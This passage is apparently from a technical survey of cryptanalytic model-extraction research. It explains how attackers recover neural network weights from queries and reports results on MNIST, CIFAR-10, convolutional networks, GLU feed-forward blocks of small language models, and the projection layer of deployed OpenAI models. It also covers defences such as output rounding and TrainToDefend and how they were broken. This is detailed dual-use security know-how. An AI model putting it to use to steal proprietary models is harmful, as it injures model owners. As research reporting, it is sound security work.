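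Liu and colleagues combine two critical points of the same neuron. Suppose its weights are (1, 2, 3). One critical point gives only the equation w₁ + w₃ = 2w₂, and the other gives only w₂ + w₃ = 5w₁. Infinitely many signatures satisfy either equation, but only (1, 2, 3) and its multiples satisfy both. In an example this small, two points from different neurons would also produce an answer, but a wrong one. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues accept a pair only if it gives more equations than unknowns, so that equations from different neurons would almost certainly contradict each other. Combining points made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

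The other error is mistaking deeper neurons for neurons of the current layer. The 2020 attack keeps signatures that recur, on the assumption that deeper neurons' signatures rarely do. But a deeper neuron receives the current layer's values through the layers in between. If the same neurons in those layers are active at two of its critical points, the layers act as the same linear map at both, and its signatures there match.

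Liu and colleagues filter these out by checking where each neuron's boundary bends. The boundary of a neuron in the current layer bends only at boundaries from earlier layers, which the attacker already knows. Liu and colleagues predict 100 further points on the boundary and query the victim there. If any of these is not a critical point, the boundary has bent at an unknown neuron and must belong to a deeper layer. Some deeper boundaries pass this test, so they also discard small groups of matching signatures and groups that often match points already known to be deep.

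False signatures are less common in wide networks, where two critical points rarely share the same active neurons. In the fourth layer of a 784-256^(16)-1 network, only 3 of 189 groups came from deeper layers. The difficulty in wide networks is the time needed to combine critical points in pairs.

To recover the signs, Liu and colleagues combine the system of equations with the wiggle. They choose an input at which the wiggle has identified some neurons as inactive with high confidence, and set those neurons' effects to zero. This leaves fewer unknowns, so the equations can determine the rest. On the 784-8^(8)-1 network, the wiggle alone found 44 of the 56 signs in layers 2 to 8, while the combination found all 56. On the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combination got none wrong. In both tests, the researchers supplied the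 correct weights of the earlier layers.

### What the end-to-end attack recovered

Liu and colleagues then ran the whole attack using only queries on three networks with eight hidden layers. They count only effective weights, those that can affect the output somewhere in the input region. They define coverage as the share of inputs in that region for which no missing weight affects the output.

| Network | Weights | Share in first layer | Effective weights recovered | Coverage | Queries | Time |
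|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3072-8^(8)-10 (CIFAR-10) | 25,104 | 97.9% | 99.90% | 73.47% | 2^29.8 | 19 h 31 min |
| 784-8^(8)-1 (MNIST) | 6,728 | 93.2% | 99.68% | 74.82% | 2^28.1 | 1 h 47 min |
| 784-16^(8)-1 (MNIST) | 14,352 | 87.4% | stopped at layer 7 | – | – | – |

Liu and colleagues extracted only the two networks of width 8 from end to end. On the network of width 16, the attack found 12 of the 16 signatures in layer 7, but not precisely enough to continue. When they supplied the earlier layers, they recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each of that network's deeper layers. They name rounding errors as the main limit on the end-to-end attack.

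The high overall percentages come mostly from the first layer, which holds nearly all the weights and is the easiest to recover. The attack recovered between 90% and 95% of the effective weights in layers 3 to 8 of the CIFAR-10 network, and between 85% and 93% in layers 5 to 8 of the smaller MNIST network. The CIFAR-10 attack used more than 900 million queries, or about 37,000 per weight, while the 2020 attack on the 784-128-1 network used about 30 per weight.

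The CIFAR-10 copy has a relative error of at most 3.64 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.04%, on the covered 73% of the input space, and the MNIST copy has an error of at most 2.96 × 10⁻⁵ on about 75%. The input space is a box in which each input value ranges from −1,000 to 1,000. Ordinary images occupy a tiny part of that box, so these percentages don't show how well the copies would do on them.

A few missing weights can affect a quarter of the inputs because some weights matter far more than others. One missing weight in layer 4 of the CIFAR-10 network affects the result on 23% of inputs. Liu and colleagues divide the missing effective weights into two kinds:

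- Query-intensive weights show up only at critical points that the search happened to miss, so more queries can recover them.
- Unreachable weights stay hidden however many queries the attacker makes. A weight affects the measurements only at critical points of the receiving neuron where the sending neuron is active. If the sending neuron is inactive at all of them, the attacker learns nothing about the weight, even though both neurons may be active together elsewhere.

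In a test with the earlier layers supplied, doubling the number of critical points on the 784-8^(8)-1 network reduced the number of query-intensive weights from 11 to 5, but all 8 unreachable weights remained. Coverage rose by less than one percentage point. The network of width 16 had no unreachable weights, and its coverage rose from 71% to 80%.

### Returning fewer digits

All these attacks measure small differences between outputs, so an obvious defence is to round the outputs. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT course project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested this on small networks. The 2020 attack succeeded in 8 of 9 runs on exact outputs, but failed in all 9 on outputs rounded to multiples of 2⁻³¹, a change of about one part in ten billion.

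They then adapted the attack to limit rounding error by measuring slopes over the longest distance that stays within one flat piece of the network's graph. The adapted attack succeeded on all six test networks with one hidden layer at a rounding step of 2⁻¹⁹, on five at 2⁻¹⁷ and on one at 2⁻¹⁵. An attack counted as successful if its average relative error was at most 50%, which is a lenient standard.

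Rounding to 2⁻¹⁵ changes the outputs by about five parts in a million, which few users would notice, so the defence still seems to degrade these six networks very little. But it may not prevent extraction, since in a preliminary test on a 10-15-15-1 network, the adapted attack produced useful copies even at the coarser step of 2⁻⁷.

An attacker can also make up for lost digits by combining the estimates from every output, as Abad and colleagues did in September 2026. Suppose switching on a neuron with signature (1, −2) changes one output's slopes by (2, −4) and another's by (−1, 2). These changes form the rows of a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the signature. With rounding errors, the measured rows are no longer exact multiples of one another, so Abad and colleagues take the closest rank-one matrix.

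The columns of the matrix are multiples of (2, −1), the neuron's effects on the two outputs. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, these effects are its outgoing weights up to a common factor. An attacker might therefore be able to work backwards from the last layer as well as forwards from the first. Abad and colleagues say that the column information does not directly strengthen end-to-end attacks, so its practical benefit for now is precision.

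### Training neurons to look alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed a defence that leaves the outputs exact and changes the training instead. Their method, TrainToDefend, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over chosen pairs of neurons in a layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the neurons' incoming weights closer together. Several neurons should then switch at nearly the same input, so the attacker should measure a mixture of their weights. Protecting the first layer can be enough, since the attack has to recover the layers in order. Kurian and Aysu report that accuracy changed by less than 1%. Existing attacks extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but had not extracted the protected ones after 48 hours.

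The example Kurian and Aysu give for the defence would let the attacker compute a correct signature, although they say it would be wrong. The example has two neurons with identical weights (a₁, a₂) and outgoing weights c₁ and c₂. The attacker measures the ratio (c₁a₂ + c₂a₂) / (c₁a₁ + c₂a₁), which simplifies to a₂/a₁, the correct value. If the biases also match, the attacker can replace both neurons with one and still get a functionally equivalent copy. The defence therefore has to rely on neurons that are similar but not identical, but an attacker who takes a small enough step can usually cross one neuron's boundary without crossing the other's.

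When NC State (2025) announced the method, its inventors expected that someone would eventually find a way around it. About a year later, in November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented one. The team examined six protected MNIST networks with first layers of 8 to 64 neurons, making about 1.6 million test moves around critical points at each of several step sizes. At steps of 10⁻⁴·⁵ or less, no move switched two first-layer neurons at once, so the attacker's measurements did not mix signals from different first-layer neurons.

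The old attack had failed at the next stage, when it sorted the measurements by neuron. Its rule treats two signatures as the same neuron if about ten of their 784 weights agree after rescaling, and neurons trained to be similar easily pass that test. In the network with 64 first-layer neurons, the rule had put them all in one group. Wu and colleagues instead look for a single scaling factor that aligns all the weights the two signatures have in common, and require the biases to agree under the same factor. This change raised recovery of the first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2⁻²²·²⁷. They did not go on to recover the signs, which similar weights may also make harder to find.

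## Attacks that see only labels, and attacks on other architectures (2024–2026)

All the attacks described so far need numerical outputs. If a service returns only the predicted label, which papers call the hard-label setting, an attacker can't measure the slopes of the logits. Those slopes change when a neuron switches, but the label normally stays the same, so the attacker can't detect critical points.

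The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest logit, by bisecting between two inputs with different labels. As long as no neuron switches, the difference between the two logits is affine, so the decision boundary is flat. The decision boundary bends where a neuron switches. Suppose that in some region the difference is x₂ + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 3. Where x₁ < 1, the neuron is inactive and the decision boundary is the line x₂ = 3. Where x₁ > 1, the neuron is active and the decision boundary is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 5. The two lines meet at (1, 3), which also lies on the neuron's boundary, x₁ = 1. A point on both a decision boundary and a neuron's boundary is called an intersection point.

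### From exponential to polynomial time

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack that achieves functional equivalence in theory. The attack works on networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether that output is positive. Multiplying the output by a positive constant never changes the label, so the copy's output can match the original's only up to such a constant.

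The attack collects points on the decision boundary under many combinations of active and inactive neurons, because each combination gives a different affine map and reveals different information about the weights. For n neurons in k hidden layers, the computing time grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k). With one hidden layer, this is about 2³³ steps for 5 neurons and 2¹¹⁴ for 10. The number of inputs affects the computing time much less. Chen and colleagues extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core.

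Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a polynomial-time attack at Eurocrypt 2025. In a network with three inputs, for example, the decision boundary is a surface of flat facets that meet in straight creases. Every crease caused by a first-layer neuron lies in the plane where that neuron's weighted sum is zero. A single crease lies in infinitely many planes, but two creases determine the plane, and therefore the neuron's signature and bias. Creases from different neurons generally don't share a plane, so the attacker can tell which ones belong to the same neuron. With more inputs, the attacker does this by computing the rank of a matrix. As in the 2020 attack, the attacker then peels off the recovered layer and moves on to the next.

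To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at an intersection point and walks along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. As with the neuron wiggle, the active side usually has the larger effect, so a switch tends to come sooner there. The attacker therefore takes a vote over 100 to 1,000 intersection points.

The tests on trained networks were not end-to-end. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the sign tests used the true weights to calculate the direction of the decision boundary and to detect when neurons switched. The tests also left out the time needed to sort the intersection points by neuron, which the Eurocrypt paper put at weeks for a million points. The Eurocrypt team later added an end-to-end demonstration on a network with 32 inputs and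 three hidden layers of 32 neurons, but they had constructed that network rather than trained it. Its hidden weight vectors are at right angles to one another, which makes the signs much easier to find.

In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, a different team (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) eliminated most of the sorting time by computing an approximate signature from each intersection point and comparing these signatures directly. Sorting 2,000 points took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the original method. On a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, they used only labels to recover all the signatures in the first two layers and 26 in the third.

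### Neurons that never switch

The polynomial running time depends on finding intersection points for every neuron. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo argued that this becomes unrealistic in deep networks. A persistent neuron is active on practically every input, so an attacker almost never finds its boundary. If p is the probability that a neuron is active, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about two in a billion for a neuron that is inactive on one input in a billion. In their tests, the share of intersection points belonging to a neuron was proportional to this probability.

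Dead neurons are as hard to find as persistent ones, but leaving them out of the copy does no harm. A persistent neuron's value varies with the input and affects every later layer, so leaving it out removes a term from every equation for the next layer. Ito and colleagues derived a bound on the resulting error and tested it by leaving out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer. Collecting more intersection points reduced the error in the tenth layer's signatures, but only down to a certain level, which was lower in wider networks.

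They then measured how rare the switches are. In 20-layer networks of width 256, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they recorded how often each neuron was active on inputs of normally distributed random numbers. In each layer, they picked out the neuron closest to being always active or always inactive. The probability of catching it in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. An attacker would therefore need a number of queries exponential in the depth to see that neuron switch, and would never see it if the neuron doesn't switch on any input.

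This is strong evidence against the assumption behind the Eurocrypt attack, although the networks were far deeper than MNIST requires. It doesn't show that every label-only attack takes exponential time. Ito and colleagues also proposed a way to avoid the problem, called cross-layer extraction.

Their method relies on a persistent neuron's ReLU never changing its input, which makes the neuron an affine map. Suppose it computes p = u₁ + 2u₂ + 10 from two values in the previous layer. A neuron in the next layer has the weighted sum 4h + 3p − 50, where h is the output of an ordinary neuron. Substituting for p gives 4h + 3u₁ + 6u₂ − 20, which is zero at the next-layer neuron's intersection points. The attacker can calculate h, u₁ and u₂ at these points and solve for the coefficients up to a common factor, provided the ordinary neuron is active at some of the points and inactive at others. The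 coefficients 3 and 6 give the persistent neuron's signature, (1, 2). The attacker can't separate its bias of 10 from the constant −20, but the copy doesn't need the bias separately.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights. These are enough to reproduce the network's function because the ReLUs on these neurons have no effect, so any set of mixtures that spans the same space will work. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the recovered space differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The tests assumed that the attacker could locate intersection points without error.

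The copy is correct only while the persistent neurons stay active and the dead ones stay inactive. If there are m such neurons and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is wrong on at most a fraction mε of inputs. The method avoids the exponential complexity by giving up exact equivalence on very rare inputs.

### A whole network from labels alone

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues carried out the first end-to-end label-only extraction of trained deep networks. They replaced the walk along the decision boundary with a sign test that needs no further queries. The attacker already knows the direction perpendicular to the boundary on each side of an intersection point. On the active side, this direction includes a multiple of the neuron's weights. In the example at the start of this section, the neuron's weights are (1, 0). The perpendicular direction is (0, 1)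 on the inactive side and (2, 1) on the active side, so only the second has a component along the weights.

In a larger network, other neurons can produce such a component by chance. The attacker therefore measures the cosine of the angle between the weights and each perpendicular direction at many intersection points, and picks the side where the cosine varies more. Neurons in trained networks often have similar weights, so Ito and colleagues also reduce the influence of directions that many neurons share.

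They first tested this step alone on a 784-128^(5)-10 network trained on MNIST, supplying the signatures and the earlier layers. With 50 intersection points per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5. The walking method found 337 from the same points, though it was designed to use more points. A further check corrected the remaining four signs.

The end-to-end attack recovered much narrower networks, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

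| Training data | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 2^32.31 | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 93 of 96 | 2^36.62 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 2^32.30 | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 95 of 96 | 2^36.62 | 99.744% |

The four missing neurons were active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. No persistent neurons appeared, so the experiment didn't test their recovery. Ito and colleagues adapted cross-layer extraction to recover unreachable weights, which the eight-layer attack on full outputs had not recovered.

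Nearly all the queries went into collecting intersection points. Each point took about 265,000 queries, because measuring the direction of the decision boundary requires a separate search for every input coordinate. The larger MNIST network has 13,984 weights and required about 106 billion queries, or 7.6 million per weight. At a million queries a second, this would take 29 hours.

The last column of the table gives the share of 100,000 Gaussian inputs on which the copy and the victim gave the same label. Label agreement is weaker evidence than matching weights. Most inputs lie some distance from a decision boundary, so a copy with noticeably wrong logits can still return the right labels. If a victim gives nearly all Gaussian inputs the same label, a function that always returns that label will score well. Random inputs also do not resemble the images the network was trained on.

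Ito and colleagues therefore compared the weights as well. After they scaled each hidden neuron's weight vector to length 1, every recovered vector was within 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ of the true one. This is much better evidence that the attack found the victim's hidden layers. The comparison doesn't cover the output layer, which may matter for the four-layer MNIST network. The copy of that network had the lowest agreement even though no hidden neuron was missing, so its errors must come from the recovered values.

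### Unknown architectures and convolutional networks

Other researchers have relaxed the 2020 assumptions about the victim's architecture. Shen and colleagues used their method of guessing layer widths one at a time, described earlier, to recover a complete 784-64-64-10 network with 54,912 weights from its full outputs. The faster version, which tests each guess during sign recovery, took 44 minutes but works only if no layer is wider than the one before. The slower version took two and a half hours and has no such restriction. They recognise the last hidden layer by checking whether each neuron has the same effect on the output at all its critical points, which is normally true only in that layer.

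Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply one small set of weights, called a kernel, at many positions in an image. Each position acts as a neuron whose input is only a small patch of the image. Many of these networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group of neighbouring positions. Max pooling creates a new kind of corner, where two positions tie for the largest value.

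Chen, Tang and colleagues took advantage of the shared weights by combining intersection points from different positions, which all carry information about the same kernel. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network, from labels alone in 12.65 hours with about 2 billion queries. The two layers have 2,550 weights, and the largest error was about 10⁻¹¹. They knew the architecture and did not recover the fully connected layers that follow.

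Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, infer the architecture of convolutional layers from the positions of nonzero entries in recovered weight vectors. A 5 × 5 kernel leaves a 5 × 5 patch of nonzero entries, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. A fully connected neuron has nonzero weights everywhere. At a tie between two positions, the nonzero entries cover both patches, which helps reveal the pooling window. The method works with either full outputs or labels, and it found the right architecture for every network tested, including those from earlier attacks on convolutional networks. It needs other attacks to recover the exact weights and the fully connected layers.

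### Smooth activations and transformer blocks

Modern language models are transformers. They alternate attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, with feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. These blocks usually use smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. A smooth function has no corners, so the attacker looks at curvature, or how the slope changes from point to point.

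Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented an attack on ordinary fully connected networks with such activations at CRYPTO 2026. It showed that extraction does not require ReLU, although the attacker still needs precise numerical outputs. Signs remain difficult to recover because both SiLU and GELU satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so reversing a neuron's sign changes its output only by a linear term, which has no curvature.

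*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) applies curvature measurements to single feed-forward blocks in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. It assumes the attacker can send inputs directly to the block and read its full output. A hidden neuron with weight vector w contributes a multiple of the matrix wwᵀ to the block's second derivatives. The second derivatives of different outputs combine these matrices in different proportions, so the attacker can look for one set of weight directions that fits all the outputs.

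With 8,193 queries to a block with 64 inputs, the recovered directions had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true ones for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, or angles of roughly 20 degrees. The method therefore finds approximate directions, not exact weights. Hasan and Vassilev then trained the block's remaining parameters and put the copy into the original classifier, whose labels stayed the same on more than 92% of images. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, so this is not evidence that the attack can copy a whole transformer.

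Many language models use gated blocks, in which each hidden unit multiplies two values, SiLU(g) and u. Both g and u are weighted sums of the input. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) first use curvature to find candidate directions for the weights behind g. They then query the block at x and −x to find the signs. For example, a unit with g = 2 and u = 3 at x contributes 5.285 at x and 0.715 at −x, so half the sum is 3 and half the difference is 2.285. Reversing the sign of g would change half the sum to −3 and leave half the difference unchanged. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the sizes of the weights and the sums to find the signs.

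Shi and Fu tested the attack on blocks from three small language models with public weights. They ran the blocks in 64-bit arithmetic and queried them directly.

| Model | Inputs covered | Hidden units | Outputs covered | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 1,024 of 1,024 | 3,072 | 128 of 1,024 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 of 2,048 | 8,192 | 128 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
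| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 1,152 of 1,152 | 6,912 | 1,152 of 1,152 | 4.9 × 10⁻³ |

The Gemma block has about 23.9 million weights, far more than any ReLU network that researchers have extracted end to end. But the copy is approximate, and even among the larger weights, only about 60% matched the stored values exactly. Accuracy also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. When Shi and Fu ran a Qwen block in the 16-bit format in which its weights are stored, the median error rose to 4.6% and only 2.2% of the recovered weights were exact.

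### Complete language models

The feed-forward attacks assume access that a normal language-model service doesn't provide. A customer sends text, and the earlier layers determine what reaches a given block. The later layers transform the block's output before the customer sees anything.

The final layer is easier to extract. It multiplies a hidden vector h by a projection matrix W to produce one logit for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. Because h has far fewer entries than the list of logits, all possible lists lie in a low-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects enough lists can work out the number of entries in h from the subspace's dimension, and W from the subspace itself. This determines W only up to a change of basis, because WG and G⁻¹h give the same logits as W and h for any invertible matrix G.

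In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this method on deployed models. They reconstructed the logits from the probabilities of the top tokens, using a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. For under $20, they recovered the projection matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. From these matrices, they learned that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder.

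Nobody has recovered all the weights of a complete transformer from queries. Shi and Fu call this an open problem, since an attacker would have to deal with attention layers and all the blocks before and after the target, using only the model's final outputs.
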